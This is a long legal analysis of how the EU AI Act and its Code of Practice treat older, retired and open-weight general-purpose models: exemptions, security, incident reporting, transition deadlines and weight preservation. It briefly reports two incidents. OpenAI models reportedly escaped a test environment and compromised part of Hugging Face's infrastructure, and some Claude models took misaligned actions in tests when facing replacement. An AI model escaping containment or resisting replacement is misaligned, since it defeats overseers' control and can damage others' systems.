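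That exemption may become more valuable as the AI Office develops its requirements for evaluators. In July 2026, the Office presented a workshop with a system for scoring their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. If few organisations score well, providers will compete for their time, and a company would rather use that time on a new flagship than on a model from 2025. A signatory that starts looking early enough but cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but it must treat the lack of external evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

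### Security and downloadable models

The security exemption in Commitment 6 covers a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with open weights. The provider of an exempt model does not have to apply any of the chapter's detailed protections, such as encrypting the parameters, limiting access to them and checking staff.

The exemption presumably exists because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. This marginal-risk argument works well for theft and leaks but less well for sabotage. If an intruder secretly alters a model that thousands of companies use, a better model elsewhere does not protect them. Commitment 6 also covers unauthorised access, so the exemption is broader than its apparent reason justifies.

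The AI Office has been cautious about "marginal-risk" clauses, a related idea that companies might use to justify advancing their models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. At the July meeting that CADE describes, the office insisted that these clauses were for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards. It was talking about companies' own policies, not Commitment 6, but its caution suggests that it may not read the exemption generously.

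Two models are easy to compare if one is better at everything. An open-weight model that scored 30% on ARC-AGI-2 would outscore o3, a closed model (one whose parameters are not public), which scored 3%. But ARC-AGI-2 measures abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, and OpenAI would need to know how the two models compared in other areas before it dropped any protections for o3.

In practice the results are often mixed. The following scores are invented, and each is a percentage of tasks that the model completed:

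| Test | Closed model from 2025 | Open-weight model from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71 | 88 |
| Programming | 54 | 69 |
| Questions about long documents | 62 | 80 |
| Finding security flaws in software | 30 | 41 |
| Correcting mistakes in laboratory work | 48 | 39 |

The open-weight model does better on four of the five tests and averages 63, against the closed model's 53. The closed model is exempt if "inferior" means worse overall, but not if it means worse at everything, because it is better at laboratory work.

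The wording offers some support for both readings. The rule on similarly safe models requires scores that are "all" lower or equal, while Commitment 6 leaves out the word "all", which suggests a looser test. However, signatories have agreed to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A thief who wanted help with a biological weapon would have a good reason to steal the closed model, whatever its score in mathematics. The best reading is probably that the closed model must be worse in every ability that matters for a systemic risk. It could then be better at writing poetry and still be exempt, but the model in the table would have to stay protected.

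A second open-weight model that scored 60 on the laboratory test and poorly on the others would not clearly qualify the closed model for the exemption. A thief could download both open-weight models and have no use for the closed one, but the exemption requires "at least one model" with superior capabilities, which most naturally means a single model that is better by itself.

The glossary defines "model" narrowly, so on a literal reading the exemption applies only if the downloadable model is classified too. An excellent open-weight model trained with less than 10^25 operations might not count, although a thief could download it just as easily. If classification lapsed automatically, an open-weight model could also leave the class when newer models overtook it, and the closed models that had relied on it for the exemption would need protection again. Nothing in the exemption's purpose supports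 the literal reading, so the better view is that any general-purpose model with public parameters counts.

The glossary also requires signatories to compare individual versions of models. A company may sell one version of its model with web access and another without, or keep an internal version with no safeguards. These versions usually share most of their parameters, so protecting one while leaving a weaker one unprotected makes little sense. Before relying on the exemption, a signatory should check that its strongest version is inferior to the downloadable one.

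A signatory doesn't need approval to use the exemption. It decides for itself that a better open-weight model exists, and it can lose the exemption if it trains its own model further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders. The people who signed it complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims such as evaluation results. The open-weight comparison would be a fairly easy place to start, because the AI Office can download one of the two models itself.

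A signatory whose model doesn't qualify for the exemption can still adapt its security somewhat. It decides which attackers its security should aim to stop, taking into account its models' current and likely future capabilities. These attackers must include at least insiders and outside groups not backed by a state.

### Incident reports

Reporting duties do not become lighter as a model ages. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm, and it runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved:

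- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The same deadlines apply if the signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It can miss them only in exceptional circumstances. The timetable for the later reports described in the previous section is the same for every classified model, as are the record-keeping periods.

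The security exemption does not cover reporting. If someone steals an exempt model's parameters in a serious breach, the signatory has five days to tell the AI Office, even though Commitment 6 did not require it to protect those parameters.

An old model's incidents may be harder to find because many other companies may have built the model into their products by then. Signatories commit to checking sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to making it easy for users and other companies to report problems. The resources they devote to an incident depend on its severity and the model's role in it. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields match the information that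 Commitment 9 requires.

The Commission is actively following up on incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about it, according to Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The questions, as reported, don't distinguish between new and old models.

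### Models that qualify for one exemption and not another

Two imaginary companies show how differently the comparisons can turn out.

The first company releases a new flagship every four months. Its March 2026 model is well behind its July model, so the six-monthly reports on the March model have probably stopped. But the March model is still better than anything competitors sell or anyone can download. The company has to keep it secure, and has no basis for arguing that it has lost its high-impact capabilities.

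The second company has released one large model, in 2025, and has kept making small improvements to it. Dozens of models are now more capable, including several open-weight ones. The company can drop the protections in Commitment 6 and has a strong case for asking the Commission to end the classification. But because the model is still the most capable one it sells, the company must send the AI Office an updated report every six months as long as it keeps changing the model.

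It is hard to justify by risk why the second company should report more often on a mediocre model than the first company does on one near the frontier. The drafters probably wanted each signatory to report regularly on at least its best models, and assumed that the best models of any company with these duties would be close to the frontier. That assumption would fit the small number of providers the chairs had in mind. If the compute threshold stays the same and more companies pass it, the second company's situation will become common.

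### Providers that have not signed the Code

A provider that has not signed the Code has no right to any of these exemptions. Article 55 applies to it directly, with no separate rules for older models, no six-monthly report and no exemption for models that are less capable than an open-weight one. The provider can argue that an old model needs less work, since the European Commission accepts that measures should be proportionate to the risks. It could also point to the Code and claim, for instance, that security below the level of Commitment 6 is "adequate" for a model that is less capable than an open-weight one. The Commission would find it awkward to accept this from signatories and refuse it to everyone else.

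The provider has to report incidents "without undue delay". The AI Office would probably use the Code's deadlines as a guide to what that means, but missing the Code's five-day deadline for a security breach would not automatically count as undue delay.

Providers that don't sign could also face more questions about old models. The Commission has warned them about extra requests, which it can make at any point in a model's lifecycle, and it may ask for details of changes to the model.

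Signatories are not fully protected either, because the Commission could in theory find that a signatory had used an exemption correctly and still fallen short of Article 55. This is most likely where an exemption is broader than its purpose, as with sabotage of a widely used model.

The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on how these exemptions apply to older models. No one seems to have explained officially how many models are "amongst" a provider's most capable, or what makes a model "inferior" to an open-weight one. The AI Office's 2026 material on the chapter deals mostly with other matters, such as outside evaluators, monitoring, and who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report on responsibility covers only Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to join a workshop on embedded evaluations of classified models.

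In their 2025 statement, the chairs asked for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance from the AI Office between reviews. A two-year schedule would put a review in mid-2027, about when many of the first models under the Code will be two years old. Until then, a signatory that relies on an exemption should record its reasons and the test results that support them.

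| Duty under the Code | What makes it lighter | Model used for comparison | What the signatory still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous assessment (Measure 1.2) | Lower systemic risk; earlier work that is still appropriate | None | Light tests, monitoring, and a full assessment when events require it |
| Six-monthly Model Report update (Measure 7.6) | The model is no longer among the signatory's most capable, or one of the three exceptions applies | The signatory's own models; a safe reference model for the third exception | Updates after events that undermine the justification for accepting the risks |
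| Independent outside evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Similarly safe or safer status, or no qualified evaluator available | A safe reference model | Its own evaluations |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Similarly safe or safer status | A safe reference model | All other monitoring |
| Published summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Similarly safe or safer status, or no need for publication to assess or mitigate the risk | A safe reference model for the status | The full report to the AI Office |
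| Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) | Lower systemic risk only | None | Safeguards that remain appropriate and robust |
| Security mitigations (Commitment 6) | The model is inferior to one that anyone can download | Any single open-weight model | Adequate protection under Article 55 itself |
| Serious incident reports (Commitment 9) | Nothing | None | First reports within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |

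## Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025

The duties in Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, two months before the 2025 model in the earlier examples went on sale. Providers of models already on the EU market before that date, such as o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models will probably have overtaken nearly all older models by then, so a provider could first have to comply with Article 55 long after its model stopped being among the best.

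### A deadline that the Digital Omnibus left alone

Article 111(3) requires providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" with the Act's obligations by 2 August 2027. It covers all such models, whether or not they are classified as posing systemic risk. A model counts as placed on the market when its provider first makes it available in the EU. Technology's Legal Edge points out that a model that was nearly ready in July 2025 but came out in August does not qualify for the 2027 deadline.

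Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 still had another year to comply when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that "the grace period is over", but this is true only for newer models.

The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) replaces paragraph 2 of Article 111 and adds a paragraph 4, but leaves paragraph 3 unchanged. The consolidated version on the EU AI Act's *Article 111* page also has paragraph 3 in its original wording.

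### Older high-risk systems get better terms

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk AI systems from the Act if they were on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. For example, the rules for software that ranks job applicants apply from December 2027. A company that starts selling such software in November 2027 can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting those rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change significantly.

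Recital 39 of the Omnibus clarifies that the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model of system, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change ends the exemption, and the provider then has to comply in full.

Article 111(2) gives most older AI systems a lasting exemption, but Article 111(3) only gives providers of older general-purpose models more time to comply. A company that released a model in 2023 and still sells it unchanged in August 2027 must comply by then. A likely reason for the difference is that many products can depend on one model, and their makers need its documentation however old it is.

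### What providers owe before the deadline

The European Commission writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, on its AI Act help desk website, that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to older models. On that wording, providers have no duties for these models until then. But the Act itself requires providers to "take the necessary steps" to comply by that date, which could mean they have to start work earlier. If so, a provider that had done nothing by July 2027 might already have failed to take those steps.

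The FAQ is not a strong authority on this point. The same answer gives 31 December 2030 as the date for older high-risk systems used by public authorities, whereas the Act gives 2 August 2030. It also still uses the pre-Omnibus cut-off date for high-risk systems. In its FAQ on the Guidelines, the European Commission follows the Act more closely, saying that providers of older models must comply "by" 2 August 2027.

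The Omnibus better supports the view that nothing is due earlier. The new Article 111(4) uses the same wording for providers of certain systems that generate text, images, audio or video, who must by 2 December 2026 take the necessary steps to comply with the duty to mark that content. In recital 38, the legislators call this a "transitional period of four months", counted from 2 August 2026, which would be odd if providers already had to comply during those months. The same wording presumably has the same effect in the neighbouring Article 111(3).

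The two readings differ little in practice. The Commission probably could not fine a provider in January 2027 for not taking a step that it could still take before the deadline. But the provider of an older model classified as having systemic risk cannot leave all its documentation, security and risk-assessment work until July 2027.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint its representative before placing a model on the market, and every provider must publish its training summary by the time the model is placed there. Older models are already on the market, so for them both duties can only mean that the provider must act by the deadline. The European Commission has confirmed this for the summary.

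Article 111(3) postpones the providers' obligations but does not mention the European Commission's powers. According to the Guidelines, the Commission has been able to make classification decisions since 2 August 2025, with no exception for older models. It could therefore designate an older model now, although the provider's duties would presumably still not apply until 2027.

### Later versions of an older model

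Companies often keep training a model after its launch and release the result as a new version. Paragraph 23 of the Guidelines treats all of the provider's work after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and paragraph 109 says the transition covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A version released in 2026, even one with a new name or better test results, can therefore have until August 2027 to comply if the provider built it on the same pre-training run as a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

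The AI Office first considered a stricter rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed that a model should count as distinct after a large modification by its original provider. For the systemic-risk duties, the AI Office would presume a significant change in systemic risk, and therefore a distinct model, if the modification used more than a third of the compute threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. The final Guidelines drop this limit for the original provider but keep one for other companies.

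Suppose training an older model took 2 × 10^25 operations, and in May 2026 someone gives it another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of training without a new pre-training run. The result depends on who does the work and which version of the rules applies:

| Who does the extra training | Limit on extra training | When the duties for the new version begin |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider, under the AI Office's proposal | About 3 × 10^24 operations | On release, because it is a distinct model |
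| The original provider, under the final Guidelines | None | By 2 August 2027, because it is still the older model |
| Another company, under the final Guidelines | A third of the original compute, about 6.7 × 10^24 operations | On release, because that company becomes a provider |

The other company would immediately have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for its version, but the original provider would not yet have to give it any documentation about the original model.

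Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the sentence in paragraph 109 "very welcome" for the industry. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) is more cautious. It finds that the lifecycle rule would "lend weight to an argument" that later versions keep the 2027 date, but that the Guidelines do not clearly resolve the matter. Paragraph 109 states the Commission's own view more explicitly than this suggests. Clifford Chance adds that a new large pre-training run would create a new model, which would not keep the 2027 date.

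#### The case for the longer deadline

The best argument for the Commission's result is that Article 111 treats high-risk systems and models differently. Paragraph 2 ends the exemption for a high-risk system when its design changes significantly, but paragraph 3 sets no such condition for models. When the legislators revisited the article in 2026, they explained at length how a design change affects high-risk systems but still added no similar condition for models. They also had less need for one, because the extra time for models ends in 2027 whatever the provider does.

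Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published shortly before the Guidelines, argues that it would be "farcical" if adjusting a few parameters triggered duties that did not yet apply to the whole original model. The law firm also argues that any line between minor and major changes would be arbitrary and hard to apply, and that a provider cannot meaningfully describe changes to a model's architecture when nobody has had to document the original.

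The point about small adjustments is convincing, but it only justifies protecting small adjustments. The documentation argument is weaker. Simmons & Simmons wanted the transition to cover other companies' modified versions as well, but the Commission did not extend it to them and expects those companies to document only their own modifications. The original provider could do the same more easily because it knows how it built the model.

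#### The case against it

Recital 97 of the Act says that models may be modified or fine-tuned "into new models". This wording is not limited to modifications by other companies, and the AI Office relied on it when it proposed the stricter rule. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites the same recital as part of a wider problem, the Act's lack of a clear definition of a model. The paper describes a proposal to decide whether a modified model is new by how much its behaviour has changed, measured directly or through proxies. Under that test, a 2026 version that could do much more than the 2025 original might well count as new, even if both came from the same pre-training run.

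Large changes in ability do not always need much compute. Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned downloadable models on fairly small datasets and quickly and materially changed their capabilities. Its discussion concerns modifications by companies other than the original provider, but the provider can presumably achieve at least as much.

The Commission's rule also gives a provider some reason to keep building on an old pre-training run, since a new run would make the duties apply sooner. This incentive is probably modest, because the benefit shrinks every month and a company that needs a new pre-training run to compete is unlikely to forgo it to avoid a year of compliance work.

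A bigger problem is that outsiders often cannot tell which pre-training run a release came from. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a group that campaigns on training-data transparency, treats GPT-5 as a new model for which OpenAI had to publish a full training summary immediately. That is right if OpenAI did a new large pre-training run for it. If OpenAI instead built it on the run behind a model already on the EU market, the company could claim the 2027 date. The name and launch date are not enough to establish which happened.

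Even the provider may sometimes be unsure whether it is still developing an old model or has begun a new large pre-training run. For example, continuing to train a 2025 model on several trillion new tokens could count as either. The AI Office warned in its consultation that the focus on pre-training was especially likely to change as the technology developed.

The Commission's approach is reasonable for ordinary updates. It is much harder to defend for a 2026 version that is among the best in the world, because legislators wrote Article 55 for such models. A provider that follows the Guidelines is fairly safe from the Commission, which would struggle to justify fining a provider for relying on the Commission's own published view. The provider is less safe in court, because no court has to accept the Commission's definition of a model, and Simmons & Simmons warned before the rules took effect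 that private litigation over modified models could begin immediately.

### Relief for past training data

Some of the duties concern things that the provider did years ago. Under paragraph 111 of the Guidelines, the provider of an older model does not have to retrain it, or make it unlearn material, where:

- this is not possible for actions performed in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is not available; or
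- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify these cases in its copyright policy and its training summary.

The relief matters most for the summary. The Commission's template requires a provider to list the most important internet domains it collected data from, normally the top 10% by amount of content. A provider that collected its data in 2022 and has since deleted the records cannot produce this list. It may leave out the missing information if it has made its best efforts to find it and explains in the summary what is missing and why. A provider that still has the records but prefers not to reveal them does not qualify for the relief.

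The Guidelines contain no equivalent of paragraph 111 for the Article 55 duties. There is less need for one, because a provider can test an old model in 2027 much as it would test a new one. In its consultation, the AI Office invited providers of older models with systemic risk to contact it if they foresaw difficulties. The final Guidelines instead offer support to providers of all older models.

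### One older model, with dates

Suppose a company puts a model on the EU market on 15 April 2025. Training it took 2 × 10^25 operations, so the compute presumption applies, and it is as good as any model then available. Newer models overtake it in March 2026. The company does not train it further, but still sells it as a cheap option in August 2027.

The Article 53 duties are the easy part. The company has to meet them by 2 August 2027, whatever the model's rank.

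On the lapse reading, the company never owes the Article 55 duties for this model, because the model was among the most advanced for only about eleven months, all before the deadline. On the persistence reading, all four duties begin on 2 August 2027, seventeen months after newer models overtook it. The company would then have to evaluate the model for systemic risks under Article 55 for the first time, although few people would by then regard it as especially dangerous.

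Article 111(3) exposes a weakness in the lapse reading. The frontier moves so quickly that almost every older model will have fallen behind by August 2027. If classification ended automatically, the delay in Article 111(3) would become a permanent exemption from Article 55 for nearly all of them. The legislators required providers to comply by a certain date, which suggests that they expected at least some of these models still to have the Article 55 duties then. A defender of the lapse reading can answer that Article 111(3) covers all general-purpose models, so it would still set the deadline for their Article 53 duties. The legislators may also have underestimated how fast the frontier would move.

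The persistence reading also has a difficulty, because it assumes that the model was classified while it was still at the frontier. That assumption holds if Article 111(3) postpones only the provider's obligations, since the classification rules have applied since 2 August 2025, when the model was one of the best. But if the whole Act applies to older models only from August 2027, according to the help desk's FAQ, the model was never subject to the classification rules while it was at the frontier. Its classification would then depend entirely on the compute presumption. Article 111(3) refers to obligations, which favours the view that only those are postponed.

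### Notification in 2027

The company in the example has not yet notified the Commission of its model. The Commission compares a model with those that exist at the time of notification, so if the company notified it in 2027, the Commission would compare the model with the models of 2027. The company should then have a good chance of persuading the Commission that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

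As a result, strict persistence and the decision reading differ little in practice for this model. Even if a classification can end only in the ways the Act expressly provides, the company can use one of them, because it can still attach its arguments to a notification.

If the company had instead launched the model on 5 August 2025, it would have had to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025 at the latest, and a comparison with the models of that summer would have confirmed the classification. The company would have had Article 55 duties from the start. It would now have had them for years, with no clear procedure for ending them, while an identical model launched less than four months earlier may never be subject to them.

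The company should still notify before the last day. The Commission has no deadline for answering, and it reads the Act as imposing the duties while it considers the company's arguments. If the company notifies on 1 March 2027 and the Commission accepts its arguments on 1 July, the Article 55 duties never apply to it. If it notifies on 2 August and the Commission accepts them on 1 December, the duties apply for four months. Waiting past March would add little to the company's case, since its model is already well behind the most advanced ones by then.

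Another reason to notify early is that many companies may notify in the summer of 2027. Article 52(2) describes a successful argument as exceptional. If the providers of dozens of older models all send benchmark results showing that their models are behind the frontier, the AI Office will have to deal with them at the same time and may look for a quicker solution, such as a higher compute threshold.

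### Whether notification may wait that long

The model in the example had crossed the compute threshold before the rules applied, so notification was arguably due within two weeks of 2 August 2025. A notification does not take two years to prepare, unlike a full set of evaluations, and the AI Office could supervise the transition better if it knew which older models would have to comply.

A provider can nevertheless very probably wait until 2027 to notify. Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", and notification is one of them. In paragraph 115 of the Guidelines, the Commission expected notifications within two weeks of 2 August 2025, but only for models that providers intended to place on the market after that date. Its FAQ on the Guidelines likewise describes notification as a duty for models "to be placed on the EU market". The AI Office had drawn the same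 distinction in its consultation.

It is less clear whether the provider has the usual two weeks after the deadline. The Commission allowed them in 2025, and by analogy the provider would have until 16 August 2027. But Article 111(3) requires compliance *by* 2 August 2027, so that date is safer.

The delay is more troubling when a provider keeps training an older model. Suppose such a model had used 8 × 10^24 training operations by the summer of 2025, which is below the threshold. In 2026 its provider trains it with another 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.4 × 10^25, and the new version is among the most advanced in the world. Passing the threshold would normally require a notification. But paragraph 109 applies the transition to an older model's whole lifecycle, which seems to let the provider postpone this notification until August 2027 as well.

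On the lapse reading, such a version could reach the frontier in 2026, fall behind by the summer of 2027, and never owe any Article 55 duties. The Commission can designate the model before then if it learns of it, but Article 111(3) does not exclude designated models from the longer deadline, so designation might not make the duties apply sooner. A cautious provider would notify in 2026 anyway, because a court might not accept that a new frontier version counts as a model placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

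### What providers are doing

It is unclear how the main providers are preparing their older models for the deadline. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, published shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the more than twenty signatories of the Code. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The signatures do not show when a company will start applying the Code to its older models. Under the Guidelines, a signatory's commitments are taken into account only once the corresponding obligations apply, presumably in August 2027 for those models.

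In December 2025, Open Future looked at what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data for their newer models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series. It found only brief descriptions, far less detailed than the Commission's template requires, and thought that the companies might be delaying until enforcement began in August 2026. If so, providers have even less reason to publish summaries for their older models before August 2027, when those are due.

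## Retired models, stored weights and open-weight releases

Taking a model off the market does not end its classification as a systemic-risk model. Classification under Article 51 depends on what the model can do, and Chapter V has no rule for models withdrawn from sale. The Article 55 duties therefore still formally apply, although most gradually stop requiring any action. For a closed model, monitoring ends first, reporting can continue much longer, and the duty to protect stored weights may continue indefinitely. For an open-weight model, the Code's security measures end on the day of release, but the duty to report incidents may last as long as people use the copies.

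### When a model counts as retired

The EU AI Office's Code is fairly clear that monitoring ends when a model is no longer supplied on the EU market. Its glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting "until the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". Under the Act, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

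Companies use the word "retire" more loosely. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but it made no change at that time to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of the company's chat service can still use the model and that developers can request access. Both models stayed on the market in the Code's sense.

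Claude Opus 4, which the chairs of the Code named as one of the most advanced models in July 2025, is closer to a full retirement. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company deprecated it on 14 April 2026 and retired it on 15 June, and requests to it now fail. These dates apply only to the platforms that Anthropic operates, because Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock and Google sets one for the version of Claude it manages on its own cloud. A signatory with such partners cannot assume that monitoring ends when its own service closes.

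It can also be unclear which model has been retired, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, seven weeks after Opus 4. If both came from the same run, the model in the Commission's sense was still on sale during those seven weeks. This probably matters little for monitoring, because the Code lets "model" mean the relevant version where the context requires it, and there is nothing to monitor once nobody can use that version.

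### Use after retirement

A company may keep using a model it no longer sells, for example to grade its successor's answers or write training data for the successor. The European Commission counts use as part of the lifecycle, so the Article 55 duties continue after sales end. The Code's definition of use includes use by the signatory itself, so internal use counts. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may keep using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

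Most of the work therefore continues during internal use, including the light tests, the safeguards and the tracking of incidents. The six-monthly Model Report updates stop, because they apply only to models available on the market. A signatory still has to update the report if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. Giving the old model new tools and letting it run experiments unattended could undermine those reasons, even though no customer can use the model.

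Some internal use may keep a retired model on the market. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include internal use on which the provider's products or services for others depend, and internal use that affects people's rights in the EU. If a retired model screens every customer request before the new model receives it, the provider's product depends on the old model. The Commission could well regard the old model as still available, and monitoring would then continue. The Commission's examples concern how a model first reaches the market, but it would be odd if the same use counted as supply then and not after the model is retired. This reasoning would not cover a few researchers comparing the old model with the new one, because nobody's product depends on that use.

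### Incidents that come to light later

Signatories to the Code must report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved, and the Code makes no exception for retired models. A signatory that retires a model in June would still have to report a death that occurred in May if it learns from the police in September that the model contributed to it.

Commitment 9 is slightly ambiguous. Signatories undertake to report relevant information about serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The phrase could describe the incidents, in which case the death in May is covered whenever it comes to light. But a provider could argue that it describes the reporting work, which would then end with the lifecycle. The first reading is better, because Article 55 requires reporting without mentioning a lifecycle. The provider is also in a weaker position than one whose model has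 lost its classification, because it still has the Article 55 duties.

Harm can also occur after a model's retirement. For example, a hidden fault in control software that the model wrote in 2026 might permanently damage part of a power grid in 2028. The definition of a serious incident includes harm that a model indirectly leads to, so a cautious signatory would report the damage within two days of learning of the model's connection to it. A signatory could instead argue that the model's lifecycle was over by then. Nobody seems to have settled whether using a model's output counts as using the model.

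The provider is less likely to hear about such incidents once it has stopped monitoring and receives no new user data. But signatories have also undertaken to search public sources for incidents and to take reports from outsiders, and these undertakings don't end when a model is retired.

Investigating an old incident is harder still. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. According to a recital in the Code, such information may be lost or overwritten by the time a signatory learns of an incident. A provider that deleted its logs and the model's weights at retirement could not rerun the model to find out what happened. This is a good reason to keep the weights, even though keeping them prolongs the security work.

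### Stored weights

Under Commitment 6, signatories undertake to protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted", whether or not it is still on the market. A company that retires a model and archives it must therefore keep protecting the archived copy.

Securing a model becomes easier once its weights are stored encrypted on a disconnected disk, because several of the Code's measures, such as limiting how much data an interface can send out, apply only to running models. The signatory still needs encryption, physical security, checks on staff who can access the weights, and a register of every device and location that holds a copy.

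That register also matters for deletion. The Code does not define "securely deleted", but erasing the main copy and forgetting a backup is unlikely to qualify. If a cloud partner has a copy, the provider presumably needs proof that the partner has deleted it too.

An archived model fits awkwardly into the Commission's idea of a lifecycle, because it is not in development, on the market or in use. This gives a provider that has not signed the Code only a weak argument that Article 55 no longer requires it to protect a retired model. The lifecycle language comes from a recital, while the article requires adequate protection without setting an end date. Retiring a model also does not make its weights any less usable to a thief.

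#### Promises to keep the weights

Some developers intend never to delete their models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all models it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to offer old models again and to let researchers study them. It also cites safety, because in tests some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic says that storing the weights is cheap, but that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

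Anthropic does not appear to have weakened the promise since. Its deprecations page still mentions the promise and says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

Anthropic has signed the Code, so for a classified model this promise rules out deletion, one of the two events that end the security measures. For example, Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. If the model is classified, Anthropic will have to protect its weights until it publishes them, the classification ends, or a more capable open-weight model triggers the exemption in Commitment 6. Open-weight models improve quickly, so the exemption will probably come first. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights would then still stand, but the Code would no longer commit it to keeping them secret.

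Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, relays the criticism that Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights lasts only as long as the company. He suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights if it closed before they were safe to release. The EU's Code likewise has no provision for a signatory that goes out of business, and a buyer that acquired the weights from its creditors and merely stored them would not obviously be a provider under the Act. Mowshowitz's arrangement would at least ensure that someone had agreed to look after the weights.

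#### Publishing a retired model

A signatory could end its security measures for a retired model by publishing the weights, but it would first have to complete a new assessment, find the risks acceptable and update the Model Report. Anyone can retrain a published model and strip out its safeguards, so an old model that was safe behind a filter might pose unacceptable risks once published. Publication also puts the model back on the market, so monitoring starts again.

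Reopening access to an unchanged model is less demanding. A provider can place a model on the market only once, so it does not have to treat the returning model as new. But after the model has spent two years in storage, its original assessment may be out of date. Before customers return, the signatory should check whether new tools or methods of attack have undermined that assessment.

If a thief published the weights instead, the Code, read literally, would release the signatory from its security measures, because the parameters would be available for download and the Code does not specify who must publish them. This makes some sense, since nobody can make the weights secret again once thousands of people have copied them. The signatory would still have to report the theft within five days and reassess the model's risks.

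### Models retired before August 2027

Opus 4 left Anthropic's own platforms more than thirteen months before the deadline for older models. OpenAI's o3 may soon follow, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page schedules older o3 snapshots (fixed versions of the model) to leave the API on 11 December 2026. For GPT-4.5, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), set a shutdown date nineteen days before the duties in Chapter V began to apply to anyone.

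It is unclear whether a provider must do anything in August 2027 for a model it has already retired. Article 111(3) covers providers of models that "have been placed on the market" before 2 August 2025, and a model that was later withdrawn was still placed on the market. On a literal reading, OpenAI would have to bring o3 into compliance even if nobody could use it any more.

The AI Office is unlikely to insist that providers meet most of the duties for a retired model. Testing a model that nobody can use would protect hardly anyone, and companies that might have needed its documentation will have moved to other models. Security is different, because stolen weights can cause harm whether or not the provider still sells the model. If the model still counts as classified and its provider has kept the weights, there is a fair case that the duty to protect them begins in August 2027. Providers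 could reasonably ask the AI Office to confirm this before then, since it affects what they do with the weights now.

### Open-weight models

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. It trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold for the compute presumption. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market. Llama 3.1 405B therefore counts as an older model, and Meta has until August 2027 to comply, three years after people could first download it.

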